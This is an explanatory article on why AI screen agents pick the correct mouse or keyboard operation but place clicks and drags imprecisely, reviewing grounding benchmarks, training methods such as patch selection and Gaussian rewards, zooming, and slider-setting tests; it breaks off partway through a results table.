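# Right action, wrong coordinates: why AI agents that operate screens choose the correct operation and execute it imprecisely

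## What an agent must get right in a single action

A screen agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It usually works from screenshots and issues mouse and keyboard actions. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including text that encodes actions. Developers use screen agents to fill in forms, test websites and collect information across many pages. The approach suits almost any program because, as *Tactile* (2026) notes, screenshots work even where an application exposes little of its structure to other software. But the agent must express each action as a type of mouse or keyboard event plus exact values, such as a pair of coordinates. Since at least 2023, researchers have found that models are better at choosing the event than at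 supplying the values.

### The loop

Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, divides the work into four steps. An application sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot, and the model returns an action. The application carries out that action in a browser or on a desktop, then sends back a new screenshot. These steps repeat until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent page for Claude, calls this the "agent loop".

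The model specifies an action, and the application carries it out. In Google's sample response, the model returns the word "click", the coordinates x = 450 and y = 120, and a short statement that it intends to click the search box. These coordinates are on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so for a browser window of 1440 by 900 pixels, the application converts them to pixel (648, 108) and clicks there. Claude instead gives coordinates in screenshot pixels.

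Anthropic and OpenAI let a model return several actions at once. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the application captures the screen only after running the whole batch in order. Every action after the first therefore depends on an assumption about what the earlier ones did. If a click misses a text field, the text typed next goes to whatever already had keyboard focus.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program to operate the interface. The program can sometimes refer to a web page's elements by name instead of by coordinates, but it still needs coordinates to move the mouse.

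### Operation and parameters

An action consists of an operation, such as click, type, scroll or drag, and parameters, which are the values the operation needs. Anthropic's interface separates the two. A left click takes one pair of coordinates, a drag takes a start pair and an end pair, scrolling takes a direction and an amount, and typing takes a string of text.

Many of these parameters depend on grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) counts the points that each action in its set requires: one for a click, a scroll or typing, two for a drag, and none for keyboard shortcuts or waiting. Typing requires a point because the action includes selecting the text field.

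When an agent clicks a "Save" button, the operation is a click and the parameter is a single point, which can be anywhere on the button.

Dragging a slider to 40 requires a correct starting point as well as a correct endpoint. Suppose the slider's track runs from x = 200 (a setting of 0) to x = 600 (a setting of 100). Each unit takes up four pixels, so the drag must end at x = 360. It must start at the handle, which is at x = 300 if the slider is set to 25 and at x = 480 if it is set to 70. The starting point is a state-dependent value, a parameter whose correct value depends on what the interface currently shows or holds. An agent that reuses the starting point from an old screenshot may miss the handle and press on an empty part of the track.

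Suppose the agent has to place the corner of a triangle at (3, 2) on a drawing canvas. If the origin of the axes is at pixel (640, 360) and one unit is 40 pixels, the corner belongs at pixel (760, 280). Nothing on the canvas marks that pixel, so the agent has to work out its position from the axes and then hit it.

### Region targets and point targets

The button and the triangle's corner differ in how much error they forgive. Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PAGER*, put the difference into two formulas. Let p be the pixel where the action lands. For a region target, such as a button with area R, the action succeeds if

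p ∈ R,

that is, if p lies anywhere inside the boundary. For a point target with reference point q, it succeeds if

‖p − q‖ ≤ ε,

that is, if the straight-line distance between p and q does not exceed a tolerance ε. In PAGE Bench, their test of geometric drawing, ε is 5 pixels on a screen of 1280 by 720.

Suppose an agent clicks 8 pixels from its target. If the target is the centre of a button 100 pixels wide and 30 high, the click still falls inside the button, and the program responds as it would to a perfect click. On the canvas, the same error exceeds the tolerance. If the click is 8 pixels too far to the right, the corner that belongs at (3, 2) is placed at (3.2, 2), and every side, angle and intersection that depends on it is wrong too.

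The distinction is partly one of degree, since the button has 3,000 acceptable pixels and the tolerance circle has about 79. A close icon 12 pixels across is technically a region target, but an 8-pixel error from its centre can miss it, just as the same error misses the corner. The canvas also differs because the agent usually has no visible object to aim at and later steps build on the exact position.

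### Scoring an action

Many benchmarks check only whether the whole task succeeded. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) observes that this makes it hard to tell how much grounding contributed to a failure. Scoring single actions against a reference solution gives more detail. Wei and colleagues use four measures to do this. For example, an agent might have to draw a line segment in four actions: open the menu of line tools, choose the segment tool, place one end, and place the other end. It does everything correctly except that it places the last point 8 pixels off.

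| Measure | What counts as correct | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation accuracy | The type of action matches the reference | 4 of 4 |
| Parameter accuracy | The values match, within the tolerance | 3 of 4 |
| Step success | Operation and parameters both match | 3 of 4 |
| Task success | Every step of the task succeeds | 0 of 1 |

The execution gap is the difference between operation accuracy and step success, which is 25 percentage points here. Benchmarks define "task" very differently. In PAGE Bench, a task is one piece of a construction and averages about four actions, while a whole geometry problem takes about 46.

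Reference scoring gives an agent no credit for saving a file with a keyboard shortcut if the reference solution clicks a button. It also combines two different errors. An agent may enter a spreadsheet formula in the wrong column because it misread the headings, or it may aim at the right menu item and click just beside it. Both count as a correct operation with wrong parameters. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "grounding error" for the near miss, where the model's written reasoning names the correct target and the type of action fits, but the coordinate misses. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice makes the same distinction, giving different causes and remedies for clicks that "land in the right area but miss the target" and clicks on the wrong element.

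Telling a misreading from a slip requires evidence of what the model was aiming at, which coordinates alone don't provide. *Tactile* makes a similar criticism of agents that rely only on screenshots: they combine choosing an object, choosing an action and checking that the action worked, which makes failures hard to attribute. An execution gap computed from operations and parameters includes misreadings as well as slips, so it overstates imprecision in the strict sense.

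### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 99% lifts task success to 82%, and finishing nine tasks in ten requires about 99.5%. *IntentCUA* (2026) puts typical tasks in OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop work, at 10 to 20 sequential steps.

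Real errors need not be independent, so the product can be too high or too low. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and half are hard, with a 90% chance of success per step, the average is still 95%. But over 20 steps the agent completes about 56% of its tasks instead of 36%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half. Loops have a similar effect. *IntentCUA* describes agents that repeat a failed action, which produces a long run of bad steps inside one task that was already going wrong. An agent that sees its mistake in the next screenshot and tries again also does better than the formula predicts, provided the benchmark judges the end result and not each step.

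The opposite happens when every task contains the same hard step. In PAGE Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, got 66.7% of single actions right. At that rate, tasks of about four independent actions would succeed roughly 18% of the time, but Wei and colleagues measured 5.8%. This is probably because a typical task there combines easy menu clicks with a harder placement on the canvas.

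### Early measurements

*You Only Look at Screens* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reported an early version of the pattern. It compared ChatGPT with Auto-GUI, a small agent trained to operate Android phones, on recorded tasks. On a general set of instructions, ChatGPT chose the right type of action 41.7% of the time, but scored only 8.5% on where to click and 4.0% on which way to scroll. Zhang and Zhang called it quite accurate at the type of action, which overstates a score below 50%, and blamed the lower-level execution. ChatGPT also worked from a text description of the screen and picked from a list of elements, so its bad clicks were wrong choices of element and don't measure pixel precision.

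Auto-GUI's scores are more direct evidence, because it worked from the image and produced coordinates. It scored 87.0% on the type of action and 58.3% on clicks. The test was lenient, counting a click as correct if it fell inside the right element or within 14% of the screen's extent from the reference point, which is up to 140 pixels on a screen 1,000 pixels across. Most of Auto-GUI's misses must therefore have been large. Zhang and Zhang wrote that clicking and scrolling did not need high-precision coordinates, which is fair for phone screens because they consist mostly of region targets.

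A year later, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoGUI*, scored the operations separately. They asked people to reproduce instructional videos for programs such as Photoshop, Premiere Pro and PowerPoint, and recorded 2,712 actions. In the execution part of the test, the model received a description of the step that already named the operation, such as clicking the "Insert" button, so the test measured only whether the model supplied the right parameters.

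GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, typed the right text or keys in 92.3% of cases. It also answered 81.3% of the scrolling questions correctly, although these were multiple-choice questions about whether to scroll up, down or not at all. With a tolerance of 100 pixels, it got only 17.7% of clicks and 2.5% of drags right. A drag counted only if both ends were close enough. If each end were independent and as accurate as a click, about 3% of drags would succeed, which is close to the observed rate. When a text-recognition tool gave the model the positions of words on the screen, click accuracy rose to 60.1%. The same calculation then predicts 36% for drags, but they reached only 11.3%, probably because many began or ended where there was no text to find.

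Lin and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning was the main bottleneck. On short PowerPoint subtasks, giving a GPT-4o agent a correct human-written plan raised its success rate from 20% to 50%, which supports that conclusion. But the agent completed none of the full PowerPoint tasks even with every step planned for it, so poor execution alone was enough to make them fail. Those tasks averaged about 48 actions, and an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would finish only about 9% of them if its errors were independent.

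Later papers have given the pattern similar names but based them on different measurements. Wei and colleagues use "Semantic-Execution Gap" for the difference between operation accuracy on single actions and success on tasks of several actions. *See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning-acting gap" for the difference between finished programs that agents build with high-level commands and those they build by dragging blocks with a mouse in Scratch, a programming language made of graphical blocks. Neither figure equals the execution gap on single steps. An agent with 90% operation accuracy and flawless parameters would complete about 66% of four-step tasks if its errors were independent, so comparing operation accuracy with task success would show a 24-point gap even though the agent made no parameter errors.

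## Clicking: how a model turns a place on the screen into numbers

A click needs only one pair of coordinates, but general-purpose models learned to supply them quite recently. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give coordinates on a screenshot. Two years later, the best models hit even small buttons most of the time, although the usual method of producing coordinates is better suited to generating words than to specifying locations.

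### From screenshot to coordinates

Software usually shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro with a screen of 3456 by 2234 pixels. Claude receives a version of about 1372 by 887, so each pixel in its image covers about 2.5 by 2.5 pixels on the real screen. A toolbar icon 40 pixels wide becomes about 16 pixels wide.

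The model's vision part then cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers describing its contents. Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba that many researchers build on, uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to *GUI-Actor* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Claude's patches may be a different size, but patches of this size would divide the MacBook screenshot into a grid of 49 columns and about 32 rows. Each patch would cover about 70 by 70 pixels of the real screen, and the toolbar icon would fill about a third of one patch. The numbers can still record where the icon lies within the patch, so the grid doesn't set a hard limit on precision, but the model has to recover that position from a compressed description.

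Finally, the language part of the model reads the patches together with the instruction and writes its answer as text, one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. The answer might be "pyautogui.click(x=0.123, y=0.234)", a command for a Python library that controls the mouse. The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, which the library's user must convert to pixels. Three decimal places are precise enough for most purposes. On the MacBook they correspond to steps of 3.5 pixels horizontally, so rounding moves the click by less than 2 pixels, and larger errors arise because the model writes the wrong digits.

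### Why places are harder than words

Wu and colleagues blame these errors on three features of the method, the first being that it teaches the model little about space. Ordinary training compares the model's text with a reference text token by token, without measuring distance on the screen. Suppose the correct x is 0.500 and the model writes one digit per token. The answer 0.499 gets all three decimal digits wrong but is less than 4 pixels off on the MacBook, while 0.900 gets only one digit wrong but is almost 1,400 pixels off. *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting numbers into digits by giving the model 1,000 special tokens, one for each position from 0 to 999. Even then, the model has to learn from examples that tokens 499 and 500 stand for neighbouring positions.

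A click anywhere on a button would work, but each training example gives only one pixel as the target, and training treats any other position as an error. The model must also work out a precise pixel position from coarse, patch-level visual features, which makes it harder to cope with unfamiliar resolutions and layouts.

Choosing an operation is much easier. Anthropic's current toolset for computer use, dated August 2026, has 17 tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming. A random choice of tool would be right once in 17 attempts, whereas a random click would hit the MacBook's toolbar icon about once in 4,800. The names of operations are also ordinary words, and an instruction such as "enter your name" makes typing the obvious choice. Since most actions are clicks, even a model biased towards clicking gets many operations right. Some of the execution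 gap would therefore exist however a model produced its coordinates.

### GUI-Actor: selecting patches instead of writing numbers

Wu and colleagues removed the written coordinates. Their model, GUI-Actor, writes a click command with a special marker in place of the coordinates. For this marker, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers that reflects both the instruction and the screenshot. An added component, the action head, compares that list with the description of every patch.

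To do so, the action head first lets the patch descriptions exchange information, so that patches belonging to the same button become more alike. It then converts the marker and each patch i into lists of equal length d, called z and zᵢ, and computes a score and a share of attention:

sᵢ = (z · zᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The shares add up to 1 and form a map of where on the screen the action belongs. During training, every patch that the target's box touches counts as correct. If a button touches six patches, each should receive a share of 1/6, and the loss measures how far the model's map departs from that pattern:

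loss = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / aᵢ),

where pᵢ is 1/6 for those six patches and 0 for all others. The model now learns the whole extent of the button instead of one arbitrary pixel on it.

The map also yields several candidate places at once. A second, smaller model can check up to 20 of them, judging each from a screenshot with a red circle drawn around the candidate. Candidates from written coordinates are less useful. When Wu and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a model that writes numbers, it mostly gave nearly identical answers, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

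ScreenSpot-Pro is a benchmark of 1,581 tasks from 23 professional programs on three operating systems. Each task pairs a high-resolution screenshot with an instruction describing a target, and a click counts if it lands inside the target's box. GUI-Actor, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, scored 40.7%, or 44.2% with the checking model. A comparison model with the same base and training data wrote coordinates and scored 15.6%. When it wrote the corners of a box instead of a point, it scored 13.8%, so information about the target's extent did not help when the model had to express it in digits.

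That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The comparison model followed a published recipe, Aguvis, whose original version had scored 22.9%. UI-TARS-7B, which also writes coordinates but had more training data, reached 35.7%. On ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, GUI-Actor led the comparison model by only 2.5 percentage points, 89.5% to 87.0%.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues left all of Qwen2-VL's existing parameters unchanged and trained only the new parts, which have about 100 million parameters. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 1.6% for the unmodified model to 22.9%, and to 35.8% with the checking model. The original model's visual features must already have contained much of the information about where things were, but the model had been unable to turn that information into correct coordinates.

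Small icons remained difficult. GUI-Actor hit 55.8% of text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 16.4% of icons. Wu and colleagues warn that a 28-pixel patch may represent icons under 10 by 10 pixels poorly. An icon can also straddle two patches. If a 10-pixel-wide icon is centred on the border, a click on the centre of either patch misses it by 9 pixels. Their checking stage therefore merges neighbouring patches and tries a point between them. GUI-Actor is even less suited to targets that are single points, and it scored poorly on canvas tasks.

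*Seg2Click* (2026) replaces the patches with a mask that marks individual pixels. With the same 3-billion-parameter base model, it scored 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points more than GUI-Actor scored without the checking model. The gain supports the complaint that patches are too coarse, but suggests that patch size caused only part of the remaining error.

### GUI-G2: rewarding near misses

Another remedy keeps the written coordinates but changes how the model learns from its attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to the same task, and a formula gives each one a reward. Earlier systems for clicking gave 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-G2* that a click one pixel outside a button then gets the same reward as one on the far side of the screen.

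GUI-G2 instead pays more the nearer an answer is to the target's centre. The model predicts a box, and its centre serves as the click. If that centre is Δx and Δy pixels from the target's centre, the point reward is

R = exp(−½ [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²]).

This is a Gaussian bell curve. Tang and colleagues chose it partly because people's recorded taps on Android phones cluster around the centres of targets in the same way. The spreads σx and σy are half the target's width and height, so larger targets tolerate larger errors. For a button 100 pixels wide, σx is 50. A click 8 pixels to the right of the centre scores 0.99, a click on the edge scores 0.61, and a click 10 pixels outside the edge still scores 0.49.

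A second term, the coverage reward, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the target. When the two boxes have the same size, it follows the same formula with ⅛ in place of ½, so it falls more slowly with distance. The total reward is the sum of both terms.

The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If every answer in the group misses, a hit-or-miss reward gives them all 0, and the model learns nothing. With the Gaussian reward, the nearest miss scores highest, and training pushes the model toward that answer.

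GUI-G2, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. The best version with a hit-or-miss reward scored 87.4%, below the 88.8% that the base model had scored without this training. When Tang and colleagues gave the Gaussian reward only for clicks inside the target, the model scored 4.9 points less than with the full method. Most of the benefit therefore came from guidance after a miss, and relatively little from encouraging the model to aim for the exact centre of a button it could already hit. Using the same spread for targets of every size reduced the score to 87.8%.

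On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-G2 scored 47.5%, compared with 26.8% for its base model. SE-GUI-7B, whose reward depends on plain distance, scored 47.3%, so the bell shape seems to matter less there than having some reward for getting closer. GUI-G2 again did worse on icons (19.6%) than on text (64.7%). The formula may contribute to this, because its rewards fade over a shorter distance for smaller targets. For an icon 12 pixels across, σx is 6, and a miss by 60 pixels gets a point reward of about 2 × 10⁻²² and a coverage reward of about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

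### SEE: crowded phone screens

ScreenSpot tasks specify what to click. During a longer task, an agent must also choose the operation, and *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored that choice separately from its execution. Their software explored popular phone apps, recorded which action led from which screen to which, and assembled long tasks from these records. The 419 test tasks average about 13 steps and come from apps that are not in the training set. Screens in SEE contain an average of 24.6 interactive elements, compared with averages of 13.6 to 17.3 in six earlier datasets.

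The agents were open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters from 2024 and 2025. In the table, grounding is the share of cases in which the agent selected the correct element, and the last four columns give accuracy by type of action. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Operation accuracy | Grounding | Step success | Tap | Swipe | Back | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 37.2 | 73.1 | 34.1 | 63.5 |
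| UI-Genie-7B | 77.6 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 36.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 63.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 76.7 | 47.0 | 45.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 67.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 39.3 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 72.4 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 69.9 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.0 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on SEE | 97.9 | 69.9 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.7 |

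The execution gap ranged from 17 points for OS-Atlas to 32 for UI-Genie. Qwen3-VL chose the right operation 93% of the time but completed only 63% of steps. Taps were harder than swipes for every model and harder than "back" for all but Qwen2.5-VL. "Back" takes no parameters and a swipe mainly needs a direction, while a tap requires picking one of about 25 elements, many of which look alike.

After training on SEE's training set, Qwen3-VL got more than 96% of swipes, "back" actions and typing right, but still missed a third of taps. What it learned about locations also carried over to other screens less well than what it learned about choosing operations. On AndroidControl, an older dataset with 13.8 elements per screen, the same training raised Qwen3-VL's operation accuracy from 87.5% to 89.1% but lowered its grounding accuracy from 85.5% to 84.2% when the model received an instruction for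 each step.

Fan and colleagues counted correct elements, not pixels, so many of these failures are probably misreadings. The results show that finding the target is harder than naming the operation, but not how often a model recognises the right icon and clicks beside it.

### Click accuracy in late 2026

Larger and newer models do much better. The table shows scores on ScreenSpot-Pro without added zooming tools. The scores for the first three models come from Wu and colleagues, those for the next two from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, and those for GPT-6 Astra from Yu and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra's text and icon scores are averages over the six fields that Yu and colleagues list separately.

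| Model | Text targets (%) | Icons (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 50.9 | 17.5 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 38.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.2 | 88.2 | 93.2 |

GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on icons in programming tools (85%) and computer-aided design (86%). It scored 97.9% on the ordinary screens of ScreenSpot-v2.

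*GroundAnything* (2026) observes that OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 examples from desktop software, seems to leave more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% on it. But Fu and colleagues note that 54 of the examples have no target on the screen, so the right response is to refuse. They leave these examples out, whereas Yu and colleagues' percentages match a count over all 564. GPT-6 Astra must have got 489 of the 564 right. Depending on how many of those were refusals, it hit between 85% and 96% of the targets that were on the screen. The lower overall score may therefore have little to do with clicking.

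Smaller open models remain well behind, and their scores depend on the test setup. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 65.2% for Qwen3.5-9B on ScreenSpot-Pro, while Yu and colleagues measured 53.1% for the same model. Differences of a few points between models from different papers therefore mean little. *BiGrounder* likewise describes icons as the hardest targets for models that predict coordinates.

### Zooming and resolution settings

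An agent can look again at part of the screen to recover some of the detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. Suppose it selects a region of 864 by 558 pixels on the MacBook, one sixteenth of the screen's area, and the application enlarges this crop to a width of 1372 pixels. The toolbar icon is now about 64 pixels across instead of 16. An error of one pixel in the crop moves the real click by 0.6 screen pixels, compared with 2.5 in the full screenshot.

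GUI-Lens first uses text recognition and a detector of interface components to list labels and their positions. The model receives this list with the screenshot and either selects a region to enlarge or proposes a click. The same model then checks each proposed click, marked on the image, against the instruction. If it rejects the click, the search restarts from the full screen. If it accepts, the software converts the click's position in the enlarged region to a position on the full screen.

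GUI-Lens raised GPT-5.5 from 74.8% to 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 from 57.4% to 82.3%. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, went from 7.5% to 69.5%. A model that rarely hits a target in the full screenshot can evidently find most of them when it gets closer views and a list of positions. Zooming alone can't account for the whole gain, because the list gives the model coordinates it would otherwise have to estimate. The list helps most with text, much as a text-recognition tool did for GPT-4o in Lin and colleagues' test. With GUI-Lens, Gemma hit 85.5% of text targets but only 43.7% of icons.

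The choice of region matters too. A simpler approach enlarges the area around the model's first guess, but if that guess is far off, the target may fall outside the crop. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one such method reached 38.0%, while GUI-Lens reached 77.5%. *MHVF* (2026) lists scores from 31.0% to 49.7% for several search methods that use the older OS-Atlas-7B; Wu and colleagues report 18.9% for the model alone. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), closer inspection raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in computer-aided design from 14.1% to 40.6%. All these methods take longer because every extra view requires another call to the model.

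Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them, and describes this as the single most effective improvement. This is because Anthropic's service limits the size of images, and an application that sends a larger one may lose track of the scale. Suppose Claude receives a picture 1372 pixels wide and correctly locates a target in the middle, at x = 686. If the application clicks at 686 on a screen 3456 pixels wide without converting the number, it misses by more than 1,000 pixels. A benchmark would record this as a correct operation with wrong parameters, even though the model made no mistake.

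Shrinking the image in advance prevents that error but doesn't restore any detail. Claude Code users can't change the size of the reduced screenshot, so Anthropic suggests enlarging text and controls in the program on screen if Claude has trouble reading them.

### When the scale or layout changes

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models click when a page changes slightly. The researchers rendered the pages from 390 steps of recorded web tasks in their original form, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with different styles and button orders. All three models tested derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

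When the instruction named the target directly, zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 89.2% for GTA1, from 91.0% to 84.9% for UI-TARS-1.5, and from 86.9% to 83.6% for the base model, although the last drop was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise positions at a fixed scale. Some clicks landed where the target had been before the zoom, which supports this. But zooming out to 70% also halves the area of every target, so the smaller targets could explain part of the drop.

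New styles and button orders barely affected the averages, but they changed the outcome of 15% of individual predictions. Of these, 378 went from hit to miss and 320 from miss to hit. An agent can therefore keep the same average score after a redesign and still miss a button it used to hit.

Changing the instruction reduced accuracy far more. When it described the target by its position, as in "click the button above 'Email'", accuracy on the original pages fell by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for the base model and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. These are mostly failures to work out which element the instruction means. Wang and colleagues also found strict execution errors. In some cases the model clicked the wrong spot near the right element, and in others its written reasoning named the right element but its coordinates were unrelated to it. They give examples of both but don't say how common each was.

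Extra training on altered pages made UI-TARS-1.5 slightly worse on average, and raising the number of examples from 6,500 to 25,000 made the decline larger. The training used a lightweight method that updates 0.04% of the parameters, so more thorough training might work better.

### Is clicking solved?

For GPT-6 Astra, clicking a clearly described target region is largely solved on ordinary screens and nearly so in professional software. Cheaper models often still need zooming or a list of positions, and even the best models make errors on small icons. An agent that clicks with 97.9% accuracy has a 65% chance of getting 20 independent clicks right without second attempts, and at 93.2% accuracy the chance falls to 24%.

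A model can score highly on clicks without being precise to the pixel. Yu and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to draw boxes around titles, tables and other parts of document pages. They scored each box by the area it shared with the true box, divided by the total area the two covered. When the required overlap was 50%, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and superfluous boxes. When it was 95%, the score fell to 34.9. For a box 100 pixels wide, the stricter standard allows a sideways shift of only about 2.5 pixels. It is hard to meet even for a detector built for document layouts, which scored 52.1. GPT-6 Astra found almost every region, but it usually placed the edges less exactly than a point target would require.

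## Setting a control to an exact value: sliders, pickers and switches

In most tests of clicking, any point on a slider counts as a hit. But to set the volume to 40, an agent has to reach one particular point on the slider. It may also have to account for the current setting, which can change the action that the same instruction requires.

### How the present setting changes the right action

Each row of this table has one goal and two possible starting states.

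| Control and goal | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Slider, set to 40 | At 25: drag from 25 to 40 | At 70: drag from 70 to 40 |
| Stepper with plus and minus buttons, set to 5 | At 2: press plus three times | At 7: press minus twice |
| Calendar, choose 25 December | Showing December: click 25 | Showing November: go forward a month, then click 25 |
| Switch, turn on | Off: click | On: do nothing |
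| Text field, enter 5 | Empty: type 5 | Containing 2: delete the 2, then type 5 |

The current setting affects only where the drag begins on the slider, but on the stepper it determines which button to press and how many times. On the switch, it determines the operation itself, which is either to flip the switch or to leave it alone. An agent can misread the current setting, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or miss its target.

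### FineState-Bench: two points and four boxes

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose the place that produces a requested setting. It uses 2,209 screenshots from desktop, web and mobile software, covering 23 kinds of control, including sliders, knobs, colour pickers, switches and resizable panes. For each screenshot, the agent must give one point on the control and another where the action must take effect, which for a drag is where the agent releases the mouse button.

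Annotators drew one box around the whole control and another around the part that matters for the requested change. They did this for the current layout and again for the layout after the change, because some actions move the control. Resizing a window, for example, moves its corner. Ji and colleagues compute four success rates from these boxes:

| Rate | Point | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
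| SR@Loc | First | Inside the whole control, in the current layout |
| SR@Int | Second | Inside the part that matters, in the current layout |
| ES-SR@Loc | First | Inside the whole control, in the final layout, and the control's state equals the goal |
| ES-SR@Int | Second | Inside the part that matters, in the final layout, and the control's state equals the goal |

In one published example, the agent has to raise a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the box around the correct spot runs from x = 1396 to x = 1438. An assistant model predicted this box, but it can stand in for the annotated one here. If the track runs from x = 1044 to x = 1524, each percentage point takes up 4.8 pixels, the handle starts at x = 1261, and the exact target is at x = 1417.

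An agent that gives x = 1261 as its first point has found the slider and passes SR@Loc. If its second point is x = 1370, it fails SR@Int, and a real slider would stop at about 68%. If its second point is x = 1400, a real slider would stop at about 74%, but the agent passes SR@Int because the point is inside the box. ES-SR@Int should catch this error because it requires a state of exactly 77.7%.

### Finding the control and hitting the right part

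All eight agents found the control much more often than they hit the right part of it. The table gives average percentages across the three platforms. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | SR@Loc | SR@Int | ES-SR@Loc | ES-SR@Int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 22.8 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.4 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
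| ShowUI-2B | 25.8 | 4.6 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.8 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Jedi-7B | 12.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The gap depended heavily on the control. Each cell in the next table lists SR@Loc, then SR@Int. A seek bar is the progress bar of a music or video player.

| Control | Gemini-2.5-Flash | UGround-7B | OS-Atlas-7B |
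|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 54.7 / 11.6 | 82.1 / 0.0 | 49.5 / 2.1 |
| Seek bar | 68.8 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 |
| Knob | 65.5 / 0.0 | 65.5 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 6.9 |
| Stepper | 80.0 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 76.7 / 33.3 |
| Switch | 66.7 / 53.8 | 64.1 / 71.8 | 71.8 / 48.7 |

Steppers and switches have visible parts to aim at, but a slider usually has no mark at 77.7%, so the agent must work out the position from the ends of the track. Steppers are also easier here than in real use because the agent gives only one operating point, so it has to pick the right arrow but doesn't have to count the presses.

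The wording of the prompts may have widened the gap for sliders. Ji and colleagues prompted models for the "first interaction point", which in a drag is the handle, but the scoring uses the point of release. A model that followed the prompt literally would locate every slider but never set one correctly. UGround's slider results look similar, at 82.1% for locating the control and 0.0% for setting it.

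The figures for single controls also rest on few cases. The percentages are consistent with counts of 95 sliders and 16 seek bars, but the full set has 291 sliders, so the breakdown apparently covers only part of the set. It also gives every model zero on both rates for date, time and colour pickers. Missing data is a likelier explanation for these zeros than the persistent weakness Ji and colleagues infer from them. A chart in the same paper shows a gap of at least 31 percentage points between the two rates for date and time pickers, which is impossible if both are zero.

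### What the hints changed

To find out why agents missed, Ji and colleagues added an assistant model. It first describes the target in words, for example as a horizontal slider labelled "Volume" with a knob on the track. Then it predicts a box around the place where the action should take effect. The agent receives the description, the box or both before it chooses its second point. Gemini-2.5-Flash, with another copy of Gemini-2.5-Flash as its assistant, achieved these ES-SR@Int scores:

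| Help given | Mobile (%) | Web (%) | Desktop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| Description only | 17.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
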